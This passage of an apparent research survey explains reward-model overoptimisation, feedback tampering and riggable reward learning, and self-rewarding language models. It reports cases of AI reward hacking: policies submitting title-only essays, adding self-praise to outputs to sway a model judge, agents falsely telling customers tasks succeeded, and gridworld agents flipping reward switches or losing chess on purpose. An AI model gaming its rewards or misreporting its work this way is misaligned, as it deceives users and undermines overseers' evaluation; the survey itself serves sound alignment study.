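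After the researchers added about 1,000 of the attacking answers to the reward model's training data as rejected examples, policies could train on the new reward model two to three times as long before their results got worse. But the search relies on two reward models disagreeing, so it can miss a bad answer that both score highly.

### Benchmarks with an answer key

A benchmark for reward models replaces the gold model with a fixed set of labelled answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) classes itself as a benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the correct answer, rather than whether it agrees with people or a model judge. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the benchmark has 1,865 cases in six categories: factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties category, a reward model has to find the best of four answers, so guessing would succeed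 a quarter of the time.

In maths, the label does not depend on anyone's rating, so a wrong answer stays wrong even if every reward model rates it above the correct one. Safety labels are harder to define independently, because somebody has to decide which requests a model should refuse. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) points out that these decisions depend on the application and on the policies of the organisation behind it. He doubts that general benchmarks can meaningfully compare reward models built for different purposes.

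Even with correct labels, a benchmark tests a reward model only on a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results for the policies trained with them.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar reversal in creative writing. Their reward models were language models that compared two stories. Some wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning models agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but policies trained on the verdict-only models reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning model also produced a better policy when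 it was 79.2% accurate than after more training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of reward model differently, so the reversal doesn't show that reasoning itself does harm.

### Errors that training and evaluation share

The gold model in that experiment had learned from Reddit votes on 21,000 pairs of stories, and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. Like the better-performing reward models, it was a verdict-only model from the Qwen3 family. To check whether it rated those models' policies highly because it shared their preferences, Raychev and colleagues had a much larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories. The larger model chose the story from the policy with the verdict-only judge 42 times, which is compatible with no difference between the policies.

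Another reason for caution is that, in one setting, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak gold rating had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories at a time misses this repetition across the collection, but anyone who read twenty of the stories would notice it.

Gao and colleagues listed correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real training. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, the gold score will keep rising as answers grow too long. In experiments with a learned gold model, answers can therefore start getting worse before the gold score falls.

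Gehrmann's experiments suggest that different models' mistakes can be strongly correlated. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were supported by the articles they summarised. The models matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, two models of that accuracy would have agreed on about 60% of the summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 89%. Some of the apparent mistakes they shared may have been errors in the human labels, but the second model's answers still added little to the first's.

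Replacing the gold model with people does not solve the problem that Casper and colleagues raised, because human approval is then both the training signal and the test. Human evaluation can catch errors that come from the reward model, but it is poor at catching errors in the raters' own judgment. If a policy exploits a quirk of the reward model, such as giving high scores to gibberish, people who read the new answers will notice. But if raters approve of a wrong answer because it sounds confident, other raters with the same weakness will approve of it too.

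Casper and colleagues think better methods could make reward models easier to evaluate, and they recommend combining safety measures that fail in different ways. Gehrmann similarly argues that developers should not train and evaluate a model with the same scorer, even though reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job. Specialised metrics can be good enough to make using a separate scorer practical. On difficult English-to-Chinese translations, a three-year-old metric with only 550 million parameters picked the better version 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

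### Tests with people and known answers

Later experiments found declines by standards other than a gold model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), human evaluators found that a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had improved after 79 steps and become much worse by step 158, though the proxy's score rose throughout. This matches the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw, but two measurements are too few to test their formula. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) tries to predict the whole curve from human ratings.

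*Better Call Reward* (2026) used legal questions with known answers. The policy answered 42 of 84 test questions correctly after 15 training steps, 37 after 30 steps, and 28 after 45 steps, while the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. On a set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong. Its answers had also grown by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. A rater without legal training might well have taken these for signs of quality, but they could not affect a comparison with the known answers.

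## An agent that learns its reward while acting: the career-advice example

When Gao and colleagues trained a policy on a proxy reward model, the policy's answers could not change the gold model, so the standard for a good answer stayed fixed. An agent that learns its reward function while acting may have no fixed standard, because its actions influence what it learns. It can sometimes get more reward by steering the learning towards a reward that is easy to get. This is a case of dependence in training. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's interference with the feedback that trains its reward function.

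They illustrate the incentive with a small grid in which an agent should collect diamonds. At the start, its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and visiting the user corrects the mistake. The grid also contains two tiles that flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both rewards to +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

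Tampering is harder to recognise when the agent only asks a question than when it has to step on a switch. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical test for whether such an agent is learning its reward or choosing it.

### Asking a parent

The main example is a child who could become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function, $R_B$, gives a reward of 10, and the doctor reward function, $R_D$, gives 1, because banking is the easier career to do well in.

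The child has two possible actions, asking the mother ($M$) or the father ($F$), and can hear two answers, "banker" ($B$) or "doctor" ($D$). That makes four possible histories: $MB$, $MD$, $FB$ and $FD$. In general, a complete history $h_n$ is the record of $n$ actions and the observation that followed each one. A reward-learning process, written $\rho$, is a rule that takes a complete history and gives the probability of each reward function:

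$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$$

For the child, $\rho$ assigns probability 1 to $R_B$ after $MB$ or $FB$, and to $R_D$ after $MD$ or $FD$.

The definition includes processes that can hardly be called learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, gives the example of a tossed coin lying on a rock. You think heads and tails are equally likely, and you will update when you see the coin in an hour. This sounds like ordinary learning unless you may also turn the coin over before you leave, because then you can decide what you will "learn".

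Whether the child is in a similar position depends on what the parents would say. There are four possible environments, $\mu_{BB}$, $\mu_{BD}$, $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. The child does not know which one it is in, but has a prior $\xi$ that assigns a probability to each.

### Uninfluenceable and riggable

Suppose the child knows that its parents agree, and thinks $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ equally likely. Either parent's answer then reveals which world the child is in, and that world already had a right career in it before the child asked. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every reward function and every complete history

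$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

The history appears on the right-hand side only as evidence about the environment. The agent's actions can change how much it learns, but not the facts it is learning about. In the example, $\eta$ assigns $R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$ and $R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$.

Now suppose the child is certain that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so that $\mu_{BD}$ has probability 1. The rule $\rho$ has not changed, but with this prior the process is riggable, because the child can pick its career by picking which parent to ask.

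To define the term, Armstrong and colleagues first take the average of the reward functions that a history might lead to:

$$e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_R P(R\mid h_n,\rho)\,R$$

They then average again over the ways the future could go, given the history so far, $h_m$, and the agent's policy, $\pi$, which here means its rule for choosing actions:

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

The process is unriggable if this expression is the same for every policy, and riggable otherwise. When the parents agree, asking either parent gives an average of $\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D$. When the child is sure the parents disagree, asking the mother gives $R_B$ and asking the father gives $R_D$.

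The condition matches a rule about evidence. If you expect a test to make you more confident in a claim on average, you should be more confident already. An honest enquiry can therefore raise or lower your confidence, but you cannot plan for it to do one rather than the other.

### No influence on average

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be manipulated. Suppose the child thinks all four environments are equally likely. The answer will be "banker" half the time whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable.

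The learning process $\rho$ is not uninfluenceable, because no $\eta$ works for $\mu_{BD}$, where the parents disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother could be in $\mu_{BB}$ or $\mu_{BD}$, and $\rho$ assigns probability 1 to $R_B$, so $\eta$ would have to assign $R_B$ to both environments. A child who hears "doctor" from the father could be in $\mu_{BD}$ or $\mu_{DD}$, and $\rho$ assigns probability 1 to $R_D$, so $\eta$ would have to assign $R_D$ to both of those. But $\eta$ cannot assign both rewards to $\mu_{BD}$, where there is no right career until the child picks a parent.

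In a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with treatment effects. A drug that helps half of its patients and harms the other half equally has no effect on average, but it affects every patient. Similarly, a process is unriggable if the agent's actions have no effect on the reward function on average, and uninfluenceable if they have no effect in any individual case.

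A chess-playing agent shows why the difference matters. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can invert its goal so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. White's victory is the goal half the time whether or not the agent inverts, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent inverts its goal and loses deliberately, which is the opposite of what its designers intended.

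Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average rewards, and therefore the same optimal behaviour, provided they may use a large enough set of environments. The construction can be odd. For the child who thinks all four environments equally likely, it assigns $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ to $\mu_{BB}$ and an equal mixture of the two careers to $\mu_{BD}$. When the mother says "banker", these two environments are equally likely, and their average is

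$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12R_B+\tfrac12R_D\right)=R_B$$

as it should be. The environment now fixes the reward, but in $\mu_{BB}$ that reward counts success as a doctor against the child, which neither parent advised. A target can be independent of the agent's actions without being one that anybody wanted.

### The gridworld experiments

To see what trained agents would do, Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a grid four squares wide and three high. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point, and the mother is two squares east. A pile of money is directly north of the start, and a stethoscope is directly south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under $R_B$, and reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under $R_D$. Every move gives a reward of −0.1 under both.

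The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and only the first answer counts. If it asks nobody, $\rho$ gives each career a probability of one half. The researchers trained a standard agent, which uses $\rho$, and a counterfactual agent, whose reward depends on what the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. They scored both agents by the mother's answer, which they treated as correct.

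| What the agent believes beforehand | Standard agent's route | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Mother, then money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Straight to the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Father, then follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
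| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Father, then follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent walks one square north to the money and earns 10 − 0.1. The standard agent takes five moves because it detours to the mother. It makes the detour because $\rho$ gives $R_B$ full probability only if the history contains her answer. The detour lowers its reward by 0.4 and gives it no information.

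In the second case, asking would commit the standard agent to medicine, where its reward is at most 1. As long as it asks nobody, half of its reward still comes from banking, so it expects going straight to the money to yield half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move, or 4.9. But the correct answer is "doctor", under which the money is worth nothing, so the agent's true reward is −0.1. It had all the information it needed to get 0.9 with the stethoscope.

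In the third case, the process is unriggable, and the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Its expected reward is 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", which averages 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the agent fetches the wrong object and its true reward is −0.3. Its average true reward over the four environments is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 2.45. In the last case, the process is uninfluenceable, and the two agents behave identically.

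### Who decided that the mother is right

The figure of 2.45 depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother's answer as correct. Nothing in the grid makes her a better judge of careers than the father. If they had chosen him instead, the standard agent's true reward would have been 5.2, and an agent that went to the mother and followed her advice would have earned a true reward of only 2.25. This choice matters less in the second case because both parents say "doctor", so the agent that avoids asking goes wrong by either parent's standard.

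Armstrong and colleagues' definitions therefore do not determine whom the agent should believe. *Learning and manipulating learning* makes the same point with two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI must learn whether people prefer cake or death. Immediately asking a random guard and believing the answer is a proper learning process, because the answer depends on facts that the AI did not create, but the AI will learn the wrong preference half the time.

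Finding the honest guard first can be worse, even though it sounds wiser. Suppose the AI updates only once it is completely sure which guard is honest, and death would be easier to provide than cake. If the honest guard seems likely to say "cake", the AI can avoid becoming completely sure, or use the delay to force that guard to say "death". According to the post, facts about the world do not establish what people prefer until somebody specifies how to infer preferences from those facts.

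### Losing under every possible reward

The pointless trip to the mother is an example of what Armstrong and colleagues call sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this if another policy is guaranteed to earn more under every reward function the process could produce. For a future banker, going straight to the money is better than the detour, and the same is true for a future doctor, who at least avoids the penalty for four moves.

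They give a simpler example based on the original question. The child is again sure that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother now costs 1 under both reward functions:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Paid under $R_B$ | 9 | 10 |
| Paid under $R_D$ | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father gives 1 more reward than asking the mother in both rows. But asking the mother also selects the top row, and asking the father selects the bottom one. The child therefore compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother.

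The paper's main theorem about riggable processes says that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling $\sigma$ replaces each reward function with another while preserving mixtures:

$$\sigma\big((1-q)R+qR'\big)=(1-q)\,\sigma(R)+q\,\sigma(R')$$

The probabilities stay the same, so the agent can push the process in the same directions as before, but those directions now lead to different rewards.

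The proof constructs a relabelling that causes the loss. If a process is riggable, at some point two actions lead to different average reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. After relabelling, $R_1$ gives a reward of 1 after the first action and 2 after the second, while $R_2$ gives −1 and 0 respectively. An agent that takes the first action ends up with $R_1$ and gets 1, and one that takes the second ends up with $R_2$ and gets 0. The agent therefore takes the first action, although the second gives a higher reward under both functions.

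By the theorem, every riggable process leads to a certain loss for some set of rewards, though not necessarily for the rewards it actually has. When asking is free, for example, the child who goes to the mother does not suffer a certain loss. An unriggable process never leads to a certain loss, however designers relabel its rewards. Designers who use learning because they do not yet know the right reward need that kind of safety.

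### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. They explain it with three instructions about an envelope:

- Maximise the reward that somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago. This is uninfluenceable, since the agent cannot change the past.
- Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour's time. This is highly riggable, because the agent can write its own reward and put it in.
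- Maximise the reward that would have been in this envelope in an hour's time if we had not turned you on. This is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write a message, but the message tells it nothing about what people would have written without it.

The same idea makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy $\pi$, and define the reward in each environment by the histories that this policy would have produced there:

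$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$$

The formula does not include the agent's actual behaviour. In the gridworld, the default policy was to walk east three times, which leads to the mother, so her answer became the correct one. If the default policy had been to walk west, the father's answer would have been correct instead.

An agent cannot observe what would have happened, so it has to predict it. Everitt and colleagues argue that it can learn to do this if people respond to it the same way in the real and hypothetical worlds. In their rocks-and-diamonds grid, an agent that has seen how the user corrects rewards can predict that going straight to the user would have led to a reward for diamonds. It then collects diamonds and has no reason to touch the switches.

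The paper also discusses a more direct method, in which the agent treats the user's intended reward as a hidden fact and all feedback as evidence about it. This resembles the standard view of RLHF labels as noisy readings of a hidden reward. But the agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from data how that reward produces feedback. The designers have to specify that relationship, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

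### What the remedy costs

If a target is uninfluenceable, people can no longer freely revise it. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process which lets people modify it while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", because an agent that can affect those people can affect their modifications. Designers who want an uninfluenceable target therefore have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, and also define the words in the instruction. If the target is what a parent would say when asked, they must specify what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues leave this problem open, and suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

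Everitt and colleagues point out that, in the counterfactual version, the agent may disregard a correction if the user noticed the mistake in the reward only because of something the agent did, since the user would not have made that correction without the agent. They add that agents with uninfluenceable targets still have a reason to seek information about those targets, which could extend to forcefully interrogating the user.

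Even an uninfluenceable target does not always protect people from manipulation. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines a reward that is fixed from the start and measures how much the agent's teacher smiles. No action can change this reward function, so the process passes both of Armstrong and colleagues' tests. The agent would still have a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling.

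### When the people change too

The parents in the example have settled answers, but *REALab* (2020) argues that an assistant can influence any feedback mechanism, because its actions now may change how its user responds later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) asks which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. It compares eight answers, three of which closely resemble the envelopes.

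If the AI serves a person's initial preferences, which is like using the envelope from an hour ago, it gains nothing by replacing them, but it may hold the person to views they would have outgrown. For example, a therapy chatbot that learns its reward from a client who currently endorses unhealthy habits of thought may keep encouraging those habits. If the AI serves the person's final preferences, which is like using the envelope in an hour's time, it is free to produce whatever preferences are easiest to satisfy.

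The third envelope corresponds to serving the preferences that a person would have developed without the AI. This lets people's views change, but it doesn't help them develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. It can also reward the AI for harmful influence. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though left to himself he would never pursue it. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into writing, which changes him into someone who hates being a poet, even though the ambition arose without the AI's influence.

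Carroll and colleagues found faults in all eight candidates. Under the most cautious one, an AI's policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person could come to have. In several of their examples, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models work on simulated tasks by day and train each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one condition, the judge was a separate, fixed model, so the learner could not alter how it was judged, but the judge still relied on users' reactions. In online shopping tasks, an early version of the judge treated polite remarks as approval even when the user had given up, and three of five learners collapsed after training on these mistaken approvals. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear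 verdict. With this version, four of five learners performed close to those trained on the true outcomes for the first two weeks, but then slowly declined.

In customer-service tasks, the judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The simulated customers could see the conversation but not the company's database, so they could not tell that the agent had failed to do what they asked.

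## A model that grades its own answers against a written standard

The judge in Kongsilp's experiments stayed fixed while the learner changed. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model as both judge and learner. The model wrote answers, scored them against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and trained on its own scores. Because the model has to interpret the rubric, and every round of training changes the model, the scores may not have an independent target, even though people wrote the rubric before training began.

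### The self-rewarding loop

The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on data from Open Assistant, a collection of answers that people had written and ranked. They used 3,200 examples to teach it to answer questions and 1,630 to teach it to judge answers. The collection contained rankings but no written judgments, so a version of the model generated the judgments, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. Human preferences therefore shaped how the model first applied the rubric.

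Each round of self-rewarding training then went as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer out of 5 against the rubric, three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and dropped the pair if the scores were equal.
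5. The model trained on the pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

The updated model both wrote and graded the answers in the next round. Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

Under the rubric, an answer earns one point for relevant information, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering the question's basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth if it is comprehensive, well organised and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and a fifth if it is "impeccably tailored" to the question, with expert knowledge and nothing extraneous. None of the criteria mentions accuracy, though "expert knowledge" may imply it.

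### Win rates and agreement with people

| | Before self-rewarding | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Pairs of answers ranked in the same order as people | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answer length, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The win rates come from another model judge, GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get better ratings, so some of the improvement may be due to length. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and the later models won more often. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reran the method on a small Llama 3 model with a control on length. The win rate rose from 26.9% after one round to 34.9% after three, then levelled off at 35.5% after four. The answers grew by only about 1%, so length does not explain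 all of the gain.

Agreement with human rankings is better evidence of how well the model judges, because people ranked the answers without consulting the model. Most of the improvement in agreement came from the human data. Before the model trained on the judging examples, it matched the human order on 65.1% of pairs. Training on those examples raised the figure to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-rewarding added only three more points.

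The model improved little or not at all on questions with known answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their training prompts had little to do with such skills. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at maths.

Other methods train the model's judging as well as its answers. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model also evaluates its own judgments. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* has copies of one policy criticise each other's solutions, and rewards criticism that helps another copy improve. Without using external judges or known answers, it reports consistent gains over self-rewarding baselines.

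### The rubric and its reader

A written rubric makes it possible for the model's scores to be wrong. If the model gives 5 points to an answer that ignores the question, anyone who reads the rubric can see the mistake. In Hart's game of "scorer's discretion", a spectator had no such rule to cite against the scorer.

During training, however, nobody checks the model's scores against the rubric. The rubric defines the target independently of those scores, as far as its wording is clear, but the only measurement of the target comes from the model. Each round of training also changes the model that will score the next round, so later scores depend partly on earlier ones.

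The wording can greatly affect the scores. Yuan and colleagues also tried a five-point prompt that described levels of quality as multiple-choice options instead of points to add up. With that prompt, a model that had not yet trained on judging examples matched the human order on 26.6% of pairs, compared with 65.1% for the additive rubric. The model had to score quality out of 5 under both prompts, so a general request to rate quality leaves much of the target unspecified.

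A constitution, a set of written principles for a model's behaviour, has the same limitation. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model gives feedback on answers, and that feedback trains a separate reward model. The reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so its interpretation of the principles does not drift with the policy, but that interpretation still comes from a model.

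*Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) directly trains a judge to interpret a constitution. The judge receives the constitution in its prompt, reasons from it about a piece of scientific writing, and then reconsiders its verdict. It gets the highest reward for correcting a mistake and a heavy penalty for abandoning a correct verdict. Assigning these rewards requires knowing the correct verdict, which the constitution alone does not provide.

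### Self-preference bias

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models showed the bias, and it persisted when the researchers removed the scoring criteria.

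The eight models cannot all have ranked their own answers correctly, even though the other judges they are compared with may be wrong too. The places from one to eight average 4.5, so if each question has one correct order, the models' own answers must average 4.5 in that order. The gap of 1.22 places implies that the models ranked their own answers at about 3.4 on average.

More precise criteria do not necessarily remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often a judge passed answers that had failed, then divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

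On the coding tests, the ratio was clearly above 1 for 8 of 12 judges. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, but its ratio was about 20 because its few errors were heavily concentrated on its own code. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may misunderstand it in the same way when judging the code, so these errors don't necessarily show favouritism.

The evidence was weaker for the text instructions, where only two judges had ratios significantly above 1. A panel of five judges reduced self-preference on those instructions but did not eliminate it. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, Pombal and colleagues had to use the majority verdict of five model judges as the reference. Self-preference shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points, but both Llama judges were less lenient with their own answers than with those of unrelated models.

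These results don't apply directly to the self-rewarding loop. All four answers there come from the same model, so an equal bonus for each would cancel out. The bias would matter if the judge favoured whichever answer was most typical of the model. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues that suggests judges may do this. In that work, model judges rated text with low perplexity, which is text a model can easily predict, more highly than people did. A loop with this bias would push a model further towards what it already tends to write.

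### Two conflicting rewards in one model

A model trained with DPO contains a second reward besides the scores it gives as a judge. This reward is the log ratio that the Oxford team calculated for Llama and Gemma, here taken between the trained model and its starting point. It is high for answers the model has in effect learned to prefer.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of the self-rewarding method on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and checked which answer in each pair each of the two rewards scored higher. The rewards disagreed on between 48% and 53% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance.

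The model had just trained on some of those pairs. For these, the log ratio should mostly reproduce the labels from the previous round's judge. Zhou and colleagues therefore interpret the disagreement as mainly between the current judge and the previous one. If so, training changed how the model applied the scoring prompt on nearly half the pairs, and some of the labels it had just learned from were wrong by its own later judgment.

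Their remedy is to train the two rewards to agree and use only the pairs on which they do. This improved the model's win rate, but two rewards inside one model can also agree on a wrong answer.

### Rewriting the rubric

Keeping the rubric and the judge fixed doesn't solve the problem either. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that fixed criteria can miss new kinds of answers that appear as the policy changes. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, saw an extreme example when they trained a small model to write essays. A much larger, separate model scored the essays using a fixed prompt written by experts. The small model learned to submit only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility", and still often scored 4 or 5 out of 5. All three runs with this setup failed.

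Kim and colleagues' alternative, Meta Policy Optimization, rewrites the judging prompt during training. After every ten batches, another large model processes the task, the current rubric, and a sample of scored essays. It checks for loopholes in the rubric, then adds or refines criteria. Policies trained this way also sometimes produced title-only essays and answers in Chinese, but the rewrites corrected these problems. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the resulting essays beat those from policies trained with fixed prompts.

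Rewriting the rubrics also makes the reward harder to interpret. The raw reward rose during training partly because the rewritten rubrics had more criteria and more available points. Later rubrics were also stricter, so the same essays earned a smaller share of those points. The rise in raw reward therefore does not show how much the essays improved.

The final comparisons have a related problem. On summaries of legislation, the evolving rubric produced the closest match to human-written summaries, but GPT-4o preferred those from a policy trained with a fixed prompt that GPT-4o had helped write. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favoured its own criteria, but did not test this. Their method did have some success by outside standards. On a set of ethical dilemmas, its policy matched the community's verdict 68.6% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a policy trained with the initial prompt.

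When no reference solutions are available, the rewriting model can base the new rubric only on the task description and its own judgment of what makes an essay good. If that judgment is wrong, the new rubric can be wrong in the same way. *MetaRubric* (2026) limits this risk by revising the descriptions of the criteria during training while keeping the original requirements.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used known outcomes to revise a rubric. One small Qwen model acted as both customer-service agent and judge, and a program compared the final database with the correct one to determine whether each task had succeeded. The researchers collected cases where the judge's verdict was wrong, and a model used them to propose revisions to the rubric. They kept the version whose verdicts best matched the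 known outcomes on a separate set of tasks. The judge then applied this fixed rubric to new tasks without access to the database.

Under the new rubric, the judge had to look for evidence that the agent had carried out the request. In one case, the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, although the booking system had returned a payment error. The judge accepted this under a generic rubric but not under the new one.

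Overall, the judge wrongly passed 6 of 52 failures with the new rubric, down from 9 with the generic one. That is a reduction of a third, though the paper calls it roughly half as many. The two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three test cases. The new rubric's verdict was correct in all three, but if the rubrics were equally accurate, all three would still favour the same one a quarter of the time. With either rubric, the judge passed only two of the ten real successes.

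The experiment used the rubric only to evaluate agents, not to train them, so nobody knows how long a policy trained against it would take to find loopholes. Quinn and colleagues also acknowledge that without labelled outcomes, their method reduces to the generic rubric it started from.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea during training. The same model writes the rubrics and solves the tasks, so rewarding it for high rubric scores could lead it to write lenient rubrics. The method instead rewards the model for writing rubrics that rank several attempts at a task in the same order as their verified outcomes. During ordinary use, the model scores its work with its own frozen rubric.

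For writing, examples from experts can serve as the outside evidence. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), model-written sections of scientific papers initially rated higher than sections by human experts under rubrics that a model had written. The researchers repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics, using examples from eight papers, and by the fourth revision the experts' sections rated higher. The method assumes that the experts' sections were better, and the study used only 13 papers in total.

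### Self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) combined a rubric with a reward that did not depend on a judge's opinion. The team trained language models to predict what a computer would return after an agent's action, such as the output of a terminal command. A model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the reward was the average score multiplied by 5, for a maximum of 25. For some of the data, a program also checked the prediction and gave either 0 or 25.

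The policy learned to raise the judge's scores by adding self-praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or by repeating key terms from the judge's prompt. A real terminal would not have printed these phrases, so they made the predictions less accurate.

The team countered this in three ways. The judge saw only the predicted output, not the policy's reasoning. When only one output was correct, the judge had to require an exact match, so praise earned no reward in those cases. And the program's verdicts were what the team calls an objective anchor, because wording could not influence them.

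The team mixed the rubric and program rewards in a ratio of 9 to 1. If this is a weighted average for each prediction, failing the program's check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while persuading the judge to add one point in every category raises it by 4.5. Self-praise that persuaded the judge could then still raise the reward overall, so the anchor was not enough without the other two measures.

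### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for the success of self-rewarding training. Their model does not use a rubric. The reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the logarithm of the probability that the current model, $\pi_t$, gives it:

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$$

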